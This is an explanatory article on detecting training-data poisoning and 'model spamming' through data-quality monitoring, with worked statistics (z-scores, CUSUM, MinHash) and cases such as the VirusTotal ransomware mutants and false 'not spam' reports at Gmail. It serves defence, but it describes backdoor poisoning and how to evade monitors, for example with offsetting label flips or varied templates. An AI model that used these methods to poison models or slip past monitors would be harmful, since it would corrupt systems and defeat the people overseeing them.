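# Detecting data poisoning and model spamming by monitoring data quality

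## What are data poisoning and model spamming, and what can a monitor see of them?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Model spamming means flooding a machine-learning system with junk inputs, fake feedback or machine-made content, so that its outputs become less useful or the people reviewing them become less effective. Both are possible because learning systems need a great deal of data and their operators take much of it from strangers. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset makers often invite outsiders to contribute, whereas ordinary computer security keeps them out with firewalls and passwords.

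One defence is to monitor data quality. An operator computes quality metrics for each delivery of data, such as its volume, its missing values, its duplicates or the share of each label, and compares them with a baseline, the past behaviour of the same metrics. Operators usually do this to catch accidental errors. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that data should be monitored because errors in the input can cancel any gain in a model's speed or accuracy. Whether the operator can also detect a deliberate attack with these metrics depends on where the attacker can write to the system and where the operator takes the measurements.

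### A pipeline that retrains itself

Suppose an email provider runs a spam filter and retrains it every night on the day's mail. Each day's mail is a batch, the set of records that enters the pipeline in one delivery. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, Google's pipelines work in much the same way. When a new batch arrives, the pipeline takes in the data, validates it, trains a model and deploys it to serve users.

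The provider retrains because of drift, the change over time in the data or in its relation to the labels. For example, spammers change their wording, so an old filter misses new spam. But nightly retraining also gives the attacker another chance each night to poison the model, and *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) singles out continuously updated models as the case where poisoning matters most. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives an industrial example. Operators often retrain the detectors that guard industrial plants on data from the running plant, because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that it misses the real attack later.

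Collection is the stage most open to attack, because anyone who can send an email can add a record to the provider's batch. Goldblum and colleagues call this active manipulation. In passive manipulation, an outsider puts corrupted material on the web and waits for a harvesting program to collect it. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes a passive attack on Wikipedia, which periodically packages its content for download. The attacker edits pages just before the snapshot, when volunteers have no time left to revert the changes. At this stage the operator can measure the batch's volume, duplicates, missing values and spread of sources.

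In the email example, labels come from users who press a "report spam" button, so an outsider with enough accounts can create labels as well as messages. The operator can track the share of each label and how often different users disagree about the same message.

In Google's design, three components then run checks. One computes statistics over the new batch, another compares the batch with a schema (a list of the properties that the data should have), and a third feeds synthetic data to the training code to find bugs. An outsider has no direct access to these checks and seldom needs it. A competent spammer's message is a valid email with every field in place, so it will pass a schema check, but such messages may still change the batch statistics.

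Outside attackers have a harder time tampering with training, except through components the operator imports. A pretrained model from a public hub may have been poisoned during its earlier training. Esfandiari and colleagues also mention attackers who insert code into the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Metrics computed on the data would not detect that code.

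Before release, the provider tests the new filter. If the provider holds back part of the day's batch for this test, the test data will be poisoned along with the training data, and a corrupted filter can score well by agreeing with corrupted labels. The provider can avoid this by using a trusted test set, made of labelled examples that the attacker cannot influence.

Once the filter is in service, the operator can count how many messages it blocks, passes, or sends to a human reviewer. An outsider who chooses the inputs can also influence those counts. Users correct the filter's mistakes through a feedback channel, and their corrections become labels in the training data for the next night's run.

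An operator can also keep a record of provenance, meaning where each item came from and who changed it. Joint guidance from US and partner agencies, hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), recommends such tracking. It treats the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift as three separate areas of risk, though problems in these areas can look alike in a metric even when their causes differ.

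### Kinds of poisoning

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry on training data poisoning covers adding, removing or modifying samples, altering labels, and manipulating feedback and data collection. The most useful way to divide these attacks is by the attacker's goal.

Some attackers want to lower the model's overall accuracy. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because a model that is wrong often enough is unusable. The earliest known poisoning attacks were of this type. One in 2006 targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and one in 2008 targeted spam filters. In the spam attack, the attacker sends junk mail full of words from legitimate mail. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and begins to block legitimate mail.

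Other attackers want to cause particular errors while leaving the model's other behavior unchanged. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on speech recognition that changes how the model recognizes one digit spoken by one person, and attacks on recommendation systems in which fake users submit ratings to promote a chosen product. NIST calls this targeted poisoning and describes it as "notoriously challenging" to defend against. A variant causes errors across a subpopulation, such as all records that share certain features.

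A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Esfandiari and colleagues illustrate it with an image classifier. The attacker pastes a small magenta square onto some of the training images and changes their labels to "airliner". The model learns that a magenta square means an airliner, so it labels a military jet carrying the square as an airliner but classifies jets without the square as before. The attacker needs access first to the training data and later to the input that carries the trigger. Esfandiari and colleagues also cite attacks that succeed nearly 98% of the time after manipulation of as little as 0.1% of a dataset.

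An attacker with any of these aims may or may not give the poisoned examples false labels. Label flipping, which means submitting examples with false labels, requires no knowledge of the model, but NIST notes that lowering overall accuracy this way may require poisoning a large percentage of the data. It also leaves a contradiction between content and label that a careful check can look for.

Correct-label poison (the literature says "clean-label") leaves no such contradiction. It suits an attacker who can submit examples but cannot label them. In malware classification, for example, anyone can upload a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or some other outside method then supply the label. Correctly labelled examples can still do harm, as in the attack on spam filters above, where the stuffed messages really are spam. The method is subtler with images. Goldblum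 and colleagues describe attacks that start from an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog, and alter it under two constraints. The pixels must stay close to the original, so that a human still labels it "dog", and the model's internal representation of it must move close to that of another picture, the target, which the attacker wants misclassified. After training on enough of these altered pictures, the model classifies that whole neighbourhood of representations as "dog", including the target.

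### What "model spamming" covers

The term "model spamming" has no settled meaning. The closest entry in MITRE's catalogue is technique AML.T0046, "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data". Chaff is junk data sent to trigger detections or to hide other activity. In MITRE's definition, an adversary sends chaff that increases the number of detections, so analysts at the victim organisation waste time reviewing and correcting wrong inferences. The definition also covers AI agents, which use a model to take actions as well as give answers. An adversary may spam an agent with excessive low-severity events that somebody has to audit, or with actions that require human approval, so the people who oversee the agent spend their time on trivial reviews.

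MITRE rates the technique "Feasible", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as having worked in a research or academic setting. MITRE rates training data poisoning "Realized", meaning that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The case for taking chaff seriously is therefore based, for now, more on plausibility than on recorded attacks.

AML.T0046 is close to three other entries. Denial of AI Service floods the system with requests to slow or stop it, and Cost Harvesting drives up the victim's computing bill. AML.T0046 differs from these two because it uses up reviewers' attention. It has more in common with Erode AI Model Integrity, where wasted staff time is also part of the damage. In that attack, the adversary feeds the model inputs that degrade its performance until the organisation loses confidence in it and goes back to doing the work by hand.

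Other writers use similar terms for different things. In *The History of Digital Spam* (2019), Emilio Ferrara uses "spamming into AI" to mean either injecting unwanted information into training data, which is data poisoning, or showing misleading inputs to a deployed system. *Machine Generated Text* (2022) covers the flooding of social websites with text written by a language model, which harms the site and its users but need not target any particular model.

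Here model spamming has the wide sense given at the start, which covers chaff, fake feedback such as invented ratings or false spam reports, and bulk machine-made content. In this sense it overlaps with poisoning. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives the example of a company that floods people with spam mentioning a rival's name, until their filters associate the name with spam and discard the rival's genuine promotions. A flood like this is also poisoning if the model learns from it. A model that retrains every night on whatever arrived during the day usually will, unless something removes the junk first.

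### Batches, records and outputs

An operator can measure at three levels, and an attack that is plain at one may be invisible at another.

Monitoring a batch means computing one number over the whole delivery and comparing it with the baseline. A count of duplicates reveals four hundred copies of the same complaint, even though each copy looks normal on its own. Detectors of machine-written text also work better on long passages, so *Machine Generated Text* suggests joining the comments from one user or one range of network addresses and testing them together. Batch monitoring can miss small amounts of poison because chance variation hides them. If about 20% of messages are normally labelled spam, the share in a batch of 10,000 varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. Poison making up 0.1% of that batch is ten messages, which can move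 the share by at most 0.1 points.

Monitoring single records means scoring each one for how strange it looks or how badly its label fits, then removing or holding back the worst. This filter can in principle find those ten messages. It also identifies which records to delete, whereas a jump in a batch metric shows only that something in the delivery has changed.

At the level of outputs, the operator monitors the trained model's accuracy on test examples or the mix of answers it gives in service. According to NIST, availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics because it causes a large loss of accuracy. A backdoor may not show up there, since the test examples lack the trigger. Esfandiari and colleagues object to drift tracking as a defence because many poisoning attacks similarly leave validation performance unchanged. Chaff should be easy to see in the outputs,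 since its purpose is to raise the number of detections.

### Three rates

Claims about detection methods come as rates, and it is easy to take one for another. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 messages in a batch are poisoned, and that a filter on single records produces these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
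| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of poisoned items that the method flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of clean items that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. It would be lower if poisoned items were rarer.

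Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are poisoned, and a filter has a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. More than two thirds of the messages it flags are innocent, and the attack may still succeed. If the provider deletes everything flagged, ten poisoned messages remain among 9,712, or 0.1% of the data. Esfandiari and colleagues cite backdoors that still worked nearly every time at about that proportion.

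The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor tests batches or single records. A 2% false-alarm rate on daily batches means about seven false alarms a year. The same rate on single records, at this volume, means a reviewer has to check 198 clean messages a day.

All these figures also depend on the attacker. A patient attacker spreads an attack over many batches so that no single batch looks unusual. For example, ten forged spam reports a night add up to a thousand over a hundred nights, and a baseline computed from recent batches may shift as they accumulate.

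An adaptive attacker knows or guesses the defence and tailors the attack to it. NIST classifies these attacks as white-box, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and justifies studying them as a way to test against the worst case.

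## How do quality metrics over time become an alarm?

Suppose the email provider keeps its quality metrics in a table with one row per day. The rows will differ even when nobody is attacking. To turn the table into an alarm, the operator has to choose the metrics, learn their normal values, measure how far today's batch is from them, and decide how large that distance must be before a person investigates. The same arithmetic applies to accidents and poisoned data, and the operator can use it to calculate fairly exactly how much poison a batch monitor can miss, and for how long.

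### Choosing the metrics

*Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor built for recurring data pipelines at Microsoft, which uses a typical set of metrics. For a column of numbers, these include the row count, the fraction of values that are present, the fraction that are unique, and summaries such as the mean and the maximum. For a column of text, the monitor adds the average length of the entries, the digits and punctuation in them, and the number of distinct values. Duplicates lower the unique fraction.

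Different faults change different metrics. Tu and colleagues describe two incidents at Google. In one, a network outage caused time-outs in the program that filled a column, and the number of empty values jumped. In the other, a program that recorded the age of web pages switched from days to hours, so a page 30 days old had an age of 720. The fraction of values present would reveal the first fault and the mean would reveal the second, but the row count would reveal neither. Faults like these seldom crash anything, so the model keeps running but gives worse answers. Tu and colleagues cite a case from Zinkevich and colleagues in which fixing one data fault behind a Google app recommender raised installs by 2%.

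Early tools required engineers to write every check by hand. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, by Schelter, Lange and colleagues, describes a system at Amazon in which engineers declare tests for their data, such as that a column of review IDs contains no duplicates. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation works similarly. But a large company has thousands of pipelines, and a table can have hundreds of columns. In *Towards Unsupervised Data Quality Validation on Dynamic Data*, Redyuk, Markl and Schelter (2020) also point out that people's knowledge of their data is often incomplete and that the data change anyway. They propose to find problems without hand-written rules or labelled examples of errors. Tu and colleagues likewise set the limits from the pipeline's own history.

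### Learning a baseline and setting a threshold

The simplest measure of distance is the z-score. Take today's value x_t, subtract the historical mean μ, and divide by the historical standard deviation σ:

z_t = (x_t − μ) / σ

To see what this can detect, suppose the provider receives 10,000 messages a day and users normally report 5% of them as phishing (mail that impersonates a trusted sender), a rarer label than spam. If the messages are independent, the formula used earlier for the spam share gives a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points.

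If an attacker replaces 100 of the day's messages with messages labelled phishing, the number of phishing labels rises by about 95, because about five of the originals already had that label. The share of messages labelled phishing rises by 0.95 percentage points, or 4.4 standard deviations. Replacing 20 messages raises the share by 0.19 points, or 0.9 standard deviations, and replacing five raises it by about 0.05 points, or 0.2 standard deviations.

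If the operator raises an alarm whenever z exceeds 3, a clean pipeline will produce a false alarm about once every two years. The attack with 100 messages triggers the alarm on 91% of days, but the attack with 20 triggers it on fewer than 2%, so it runs for two months on average before the first alarm.

The choice of threshold depends on what the operator is willing to assume. Tu and colleagues accept any value within β of the mean. The false-alarm rate is then at most (σ/β)² by Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. In their example, a column is on average 90% complete, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Accepting anything from 85% to 95% gives a false-alarm rate of at most 4%, and widening the range to 80–100% lowers the limit to 1%.

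The limits from Chebyshev's inequality are loose. For metrics that average over many independent records, Tu and colleagues use the normal distribution instead. To keep false alarms to 0.1%, the operator needs a range of 3.3 standard deviations on either side of the mean under the normal distribution and 31.6 under Chebyshev's inequality. In the phishing example, an attacker would have to replace about 75 messages a day to move the expected share to the edge of the narrower range, and about 725 to move it to the edge of the wider one.

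False alarms also accumulate across metrics and columns. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per column per day, an operator who watches 2,000 columns can expect two false alarms every day. Tu and colleagues therefore limit each column's total false-alarm rate, calculated as the sum of the worst-case rates of its selected tests. To choose the tests, their program damages copies of the column in up to 60 ways, covering ten kinds of error at several strengths, and repeatedly adds the test that detects the most new damage relative to its false-alarm rate. It usually settles on two or three tests per column. This selection is sensible for a company worried about missing values and changed units, but all ten kinds of error are accidental, so the procedure gives no credit to a test for detecting changes that only an attacker would make.

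An operator can make the test more sensitive by splitting the batch. Bylois, Neven and Vansummeren compute quality metrics on parts of the incoming data, so a failed test also helps locate the records responsible. Suppose all 20 forged phishing reports concern mail from one network that supplies 500 of the day's messages. That slice normally contains 25 phishing reports, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Nineteen extra reports shift its count by 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.9 for the whole batch. The added sensitivity again brings more false alarms. Twenty slices of that size, each with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, produce one roughly every 37 days.

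### Comparing whole distributions

A mean can stay where it is while the values around it change completely. To detect this, the operator compares the distribution of today's values with that of the baseline. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance:

D = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

F(v) is the fraction of records with a value of v or less. If 30% of the baseline messages and 36% of today's are at most 500 characters long, the gap at 500 is 0.06. D is the largest such gap at any length.

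The formula implies that if poison replaces 1% of a batch at random, the expected F at any point moves by at most 0.01, whatever the poison contains. Two clean batches of 10,000 records will differ by more than 0.019 by chance about one time in twenty. A KS test can therefore easily miss 100 poisoned messages, even though the same number moved the phishing share by 4.4 standard deviations. The KS test applies one threshold to the whole range of values, so the threshold has to allow for the noise in the middle of the distribution, which is much greater than the noise in a rare label's share. An operator who knows which metric an attacker wants to change does better to monitor that metric directly.

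For categorical data, TensorFlow Data Validation offers the L-infinity distance, the largest change in the share of any one category. In an example that Tu and colleagues reproduce, an engineer allows the shares of payment types to change by at most 0.01 between two sets of data. If the phishing label had the same limit, the attack with 100 messages would set off the alarm somewhat less than half the time on its first day, because it moves the label's share by 0.0095, just under the limit.

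If the defender compares each batch only with the one before, an attack is harder to detect on its second day, because both batches now contain the same amount of poison and the expected difference is back to zero. Differencing, which Tu and colleagues use for metrics that grow or follow a cycle, has a similar problem. Their program tests the change since yesterday, or since the same day last week, so that ordinary growth in traffic does not cause constant alarms, but a lasting shift then stands out only when it begins.

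### Adding up small shifts

A threshold on each day's value throws away yesterday's evidence. If the phishing share is slightly high every day for two weeks, no single day may look unusual, though the run as a whole does. A CUSUM, or cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the excess:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

The total starts at zero. Each day the operator adds the z-score and subtracts an allowance k, which keeps ordinary variation from building up. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later attack. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold h. Suppose k = 0.5, h = 5, and the z-scores on ten days are 1.4, 0.2, 1.6, 0.9, −0.3, 2.1, 1.2, 0.7, 1.5 and 1.1. The total is then 0.9, 0.6, 1.7, 2.1, 1.3, 2.9, 3.6, 3.8, 4.8 and 5.4, so the alarm goes off on the tenth day. A threshold of 3 on the daily z-scores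 would not have triggered an alarm on any of those days.

Statisticians judge such a scheme by its average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. JMP, another software maker, gives an average of 465 samples between false alarms for k = 0.5 and h = 5 when the chart detects both rises and falls. A chart that detects only rises has half as many false alarms, or about one every 931 days with one sample a day.

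For a constant shift, a standard approximation due to the statistician David Siegmund gives the average delay:

average days ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

In this formula, Δ is the shift, in standard deviations, minus k, and b is h + 1.166. The approximation is poor for very large shifts, but those are easy to calculate directly. With 100 replaced messages, the total has a 13% chance of passing 5 on the first day and is almost certain to pass it by the second. The table compares the CUSUM with a plain daily threshold for attacks of several sizes.

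| Messages replaced per day | Rise in phishing share (points) | Rise in standard deviations | Average days to alarm, daily z above 3 | Average days to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 0 | 0 | 741 | 931 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 370 | 175 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 193 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 60 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms and still detects the small attacks much sooner. It is slower only on the large attack, by less than a day, and an operator can run both charts together.

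Slower attackers place more poison before the alarm. An attacker who replaces 100 messages a day has placed about 190 by then, one who replaces 20 has placed about 260, and one who replaces five has placed about 875. If the filter trains on everything it has received, the slower attacker therefore gets more poison into the training data. If it trains only on the latest batch, the slower attacker has less influence each night, but ten poisoned messages a day still make up 0.1% of the batch. Esfandiari and colleagues cited backdoors that work at about that proportion, and the model would contain one from the first night, about seven weeks before the average alarm.

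An alarm is also weak evidence of poisoning, because a clean pipeline has roughly a one in six chance of producing a false alarm on the same chart within 175 days.

The operator can tune the chart to detect smaller shifts. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, says k should be half the shift to be detected, so the usual k = 0.5 is meant for a shift of one standard deviation. For the attack with five messages a day, k would be about 0.11, and h would have to rise to about 13.8 to keep the false alarm rate the same. By Siegmund's formula, the average delay for that attack then falls from 175 days to 97, but the delay for the attack with 20 messages grows from 13 days to 19. No setting is best against every attack, and an attacker who knows k can choose an attack size that k is poorly suited to detect.

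The total can also start above zero. With a head start of h/2, SigmaXL calculates that a two-sided chart detects a shift of one standard deviation in 6.35 samples on average, down from 10.38, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 samples to 430. A head start is useful when an operator has investigated an alarm and reset the chart but is not sure that the cause is gone.

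### When the assumptions fail

All these delays assume independent days and a baseline that is fixed and known exactly. A real mail stream satisfies neither condition.

Phishing comes in campaigns, so one high day tends to follow another. A CUSUM adds up runs of high days, including these natural ones, so it will give false alarms more often than once in 931 days. Campaigns also make the share vary more than the formula for independent messages implies. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 points rather than 0.22, and the operator has measured it correctly, the average delays for 100, 20 and five messages a day become about 4, 66 and 430 days. Most of the variation then comes from events that affect many messages at once, so collecting bigger batches hardly improves sensitivity.

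The operator has to estimate the baseline, and an average over 30 days has a standard error of 0.18 daily standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that much, every clean day looks slightly higher than it should, and the interval between false alarms shrinks from 931 days to about 225. If it is too high by the same amount, it hides most of the increase caused by an attack of five messages a day.

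Tu and colleagues report that their monitor works with as little as seven days of history, though it does best with 28. They also assume that the history is free of faults, because engineers usually check the first few runs of a new pipeline by hand. That assumption is reasonable for a fault like a missing column, but an engineer looking over a sample of mail is much less likely to notice that one message in a thousand has a false label. Any poison already in the history becomes part of the baseline, and if the baseline keeps updating, the attacker has more chances to add to it.

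### What developers have tested

Tu and colleagues ran the largest of these evaluations. They followed 1,000 numeric and 1,000 text columns from Microsoft's pipelines through 60 consecutive runs. To measure false alarms, they gave each method the previous 30 runs and tested whether it flagged the genuine next batch as faulty, 60,000 times in all. They counted every alarm as false because they had inspected 100 of the columns by hand and found no faults. To measure detection, they ran 40,000 tests in which they replaced the next batch with a similar-looking column from elsewhere in Microsoft's data. They also measured detection in a separate benchmark by injecting the ten kinds of error.

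Tu and colleagues' monitor outperformed more than 20 alternatives, and its false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen target. The Google and Amazon tools, with their recommended settings, raised few false alarms but missed many of the faults. The comparison also included the method from *Automating Data Quality Validation for Dynamic Data Ingestion* (2021), a later paper by Redyuk and three co-authors. This method treats each batch's metrics as a point and measures the average distance from a new point to its nearest neighbours in the history. Tu and colleagues attribute their monitor's advantage over such general methods to its use of known statistical properties of each metric.

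The precision in these tests depends on the benchmark's mix of four faulty batches for every six clean ones. On that mix, a hypothetical monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 99.8%. If only one real batch in a thousand were faulty, its precision would drop to 47%, and more than half of its alarms would be false. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that its method improved precision 2.1 times on average over earlier work in a case study at a large technology company. This helps the people who answer the alarms, but they can't work out from that ratio alone how many alarms will be real.

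All this work concerns data that went wrong by accident. The errors Tu and colleagues injected are also large for an attack. The mildest alter about 1% of the values or characters in a column, ten times what a backdoor may need, and many replace half the column or all of it. Even so, the monitor was worst at detecting small random changes to individual characters, which barely affect the overall distribution.

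In *Failing Loudly*, a study that included an attack, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested whether statistical tests could detect changes in two standard collections of small images. An image has too many pixels for testing each one to work well, so in the most successful version they fed the images to a trained classifier and applied a KS test to each of its output probabilities. With K outputs, they reported a shift only if at least one test was significant at the 0.05/K level, because running many tests at 0.05 would produce too many false alarms.

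With 1,000 images, this method detected 54% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images, and with 10,000 images it detected 66%. When half the images were affected, it detected 72% and 85%. Shifts that removed part of one class were hard to detect, with rates of 40% for 1,000 images and 70% for 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers might work better when a tenth of the images or fewer are affected.

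For the attack, Rabanser and colleagues altered images with a standard technique that slightly changes the pixels so that a classifier gives wrong answers. The tests detected the altered images in 43% of trials with 100 images, 83% with 1,000 and 90% with 10,000. These figures are encouraging but provide little evidence about poisoning. The altered images were inputs to a finished model, the results average over trials in which a tenth, half or all of the images were altered, and the technique was designed to fool the classifier rather than the monitor. The researchers acknowledge this last point. Their method reduces each image to a few numbers, and many different images share the same numbers, so an attacker could change the images without changing the numbers. They consider this very unlikely to happen by accident, but they write that their approach is "not put forth as a defense against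 worst-case adversarial attacks".

AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* tells customers to monitor their training data for drift, because deviations from established patterns can be early warning signs of manipulation, but it gives no detection rate. The advice is sound for an attack that resembles an accident, such as a sudden flood of phishing reports, and the calculations above give a fair idea of the delay in detecting one. But a detection rate measured on accidents can't be assumed to hold for attacks, because an attacker, unlike a broken program, can choose which metrics to disturb. For example, an attacker who can change labels might mark ten phishing messages as safe and ten safe messages as phishing. The label share, volume and number of missing values would not change, so the attack would add nothing to a CUSUM on any of them.

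## Can floods of junk inputs and false reports be recognised?

A flood works by volume, so an attacker can't keep the totals unchanged, as they could by changing ten labels one way and ten the other. The easiest way to produce that volume is to copy one item many times or have a program vary a template, so the items also tend to resemble one another. An operator can therefore look for too many items and for items that are too alike. This works well against floods produced in these ways, but much less well against an attacker who spends money or time making the junk look ordinary.

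### The marks of a flood

The simplest signal of a flood is the arrival rate. Suppose a security team normally receives 150 alerts a day. If alerts arrived independently, the daily count would have a standard deviation of √150, or about 12, and 1,000 junk alerts in a day would raise the count by more than 80 standard deviations. Real alerts come in bursts, so the true standard deviation is probably larger. Even if it were 60, the junk alerts would raise the count by about 17 standard deviations.

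Another signal is concentration in a few accounts or addresses. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives an example from a Massachusetts lottery. In 2005, several gambling groups noticed that a $2 ticket returned $2.30 on average whenever the lottery split its jackpot among all players, which it did once the pool passed $2 million. A group from MIT bought enough tickets to force a split three weeks earlier than expected. The lottery organisation detected the surge, which came from very few retailers.

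Timestamps can reveal automated submissions. If users file 500 reports a day, one arrives about every three minutes, so 40 in one minute are suspicious even when the daily total is normal. But a popular newsletter or a real virus outbreak can also cause a burst, so the operator needs to check what the reported items contain.

### Grouping near-copies

An operator can easily find exact copies by computing a hash of each item, a short number derived from its content, and counting how often each hash occurs. But an ordinary hash changes completely when one character changes, so an attacker can defeat this count by adding a random word to each copy. Similarity hashes are designed to match when items are nearly the same.

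One widely used version is MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s to find near-copies of web pages. It treats a message as the set of all its three-word sequences and measures the similarity of two messages A and B as the share of sequences they have in common:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A 100-word message contains 98 three-word sequences. Replacing one word in the middle changes three of them, so the old and new versions share 95 of the 101 sequences found in either one, a similarity of 0.94.

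Comparing every pair in a batch of 10,000 messages would take about 50 million comparisons. To avoid this, MinHash gives every sequence a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number in each message. Two messages keep the same smallest number with probability J. The program repeats this with, for example, 100 different numberings, so each message ends up with a list of 100 numbers. It then cuts the list into 20 bands of five and puts two messages in the same group if any whole band matches. The probability of a match is:

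P = 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

Messages with a similarity of 0.94 are almost certain to match. Unrelated messages that share 1% of their sequences match in about two of every billion pairs.

Sending more messages also makes the flood easier to recognise here. Suppose a program makes each message by replacing ten well-spaced words in the same 100-word template. Two messages with different words replaced may share only 38 of their 158 distinct three-word sequences, and such a pair matches just 1.6% of the time. But in a flood of 1,000 messages, each would still match about 16 others on average, so chains of matches would join most of the flood into one group. The attacker can prevent this by replacing every third word, which leaves none of the template's three-word sequences intact.

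Alerts and log entries have fixed fields, so they can be compared with a simpler measure. *Reducing the Cognitive Load on Analysts Through Hamming Distance Based Alert Aggregation* groups records by Hamming distance, the number of fields in which two records differ. At a distance of 1, for example, two alerts that differ only in source address go in the same group. The method works on network alerts, Windows security alerts and logs of traffic and domain-name requests.

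### The VirusTotal mutants

A 2020 flood described in MITRE's catalogue shows how the signals work together. Researchers at McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that somebody had quickly submitted many samples of that family to VirusTotal, a platform where people share suspicious files and security companies collect them.

The researchers then compared the samples and found that the files all contained equivalent text strings. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into a runnable program. Criminals who release many versions of their ransomware would normally compile them at different times, so the shared time suggested that somebody had altered a single original after compiling it.

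An unknown actor took one sample of a common ransomware family and produced "mutant" variants of it with metame, a publicly available program that rewrites the instructions in an existing executable file. The actor then uploaded the mutants. Most of them would not run, but several security vendors began to classify them as part of the ransomware family. MITRE treats the case as poisoning because the mutants entered the data from which models learn to recognise that family.

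The first clue was a rise in the count for one family. Such a rise can be obvious in that family's count but hidden in the total for a platform that receives files of every kind. From the count, the researchers could tell only that something was odd, and they needed the similarity checks to rule out a real outbreak.

The detection also came late, because files had already received the label when the researchers noticed a rise in reports of the family. MITRE gives neither the number of mutants nor any measure of how much worse the vendors' models became, so the case proves that such a flood can be recognised but not that anyone recognised it in time. An attacker who had read the report could quite easily avoid one of the clues by writing a different compile time into each file.

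### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Spammers can also flood the feedback channel. A spammer with many accounts can mark his own messages as "not spam" to teach the filter that they are legitimate.

Spammers were using false reports before today's filters existed. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a Connecticut spammer over messages that phony webmail accounts had marked as "not spam". *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used bots to cast "not spam" votes from large collections of compromised accounts. The false votes kept the spammers' network addresses in good standing, so they could send spam for longer.

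Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many reports each attempt involved, how soon Google noticed, or whether the filter got worse. Attempts too small or slow to stand out would not be in the count.

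He doesn't say what Google did about those four attempts either, but he recommends three general defences. Operators should limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or addresses, compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic before release, and require the new classifier to pass a test on a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content. That dataset can be trusted if attackers cannot influence it.

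Limiting each user's influence works even if the monitor never detects the flood. Suppose 200 accounts each file 500 false reports, for a total of 100,000. If the provider counts at most five reports per account, only 1,000 count, and the attacker would need 20,000 accounts to get 100,000 counted. Bursztein also suggests giving each further report from the same user less weight. If a user's nth report had a weight of 1/n, for example, 500 reports from one user would have a total weight of about 6.8.

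Capping each user's influence also discards honest work, because a careful user who corrects fifty real mistakes gets no more say than one who corrects five. This is probably acceptable for spam, where millions of people send reports. In a system with only a few expert reviewers, the cap could remove most of the useful feedback.

### Floods aimed at reviewers

Chaff is meant to use up people's attention, and the oldest well-documented examples come from intrusion-detection systems. These systems monitor network traffic and raise an alert when it matches a signature, a pattern typical of a known attack. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) describes two tools from the early 2000s, Stick and Snot, that read the public signatures of Snort, a popular system, and generated harmless traffic to match them. A flood of this traffic can fill the system's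 storage, overload its software, and overwhelm the analyst with false alerts.

Suppose a team can review 200 alerts a day. On a normal day 150 arrive, of which 30 are real attacks, and the team reviews them all. An attacker then adds 1,000 junk alerts. If the team picks 200 of the 1,150 at random, each alert has a 17% chance of review, so the team reviews about five of the 30 real attacks. If it saves the other 950 for later, it needs 19 normal days to clear them, because it can review only 50 extra alerts a day.

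Grouping restores the coverage if the junk is repetitive. Suppose the team reviews one alert from each group of junk and the real alerts remain separate:

| Groups of junk | Items to review | Real alerts reviewed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no two alike) | 1,150 | 5 |
| 250 | 400 | 15 |
| 100 | 250 | 24 |
| 50 or fewer | 200 or fewer | 30 |

The team only needs to sort 1,000 alerts into 50 groups, without having to identify which are junk. This is easy if a tool has sent the same packet repeatedly with different addresses.

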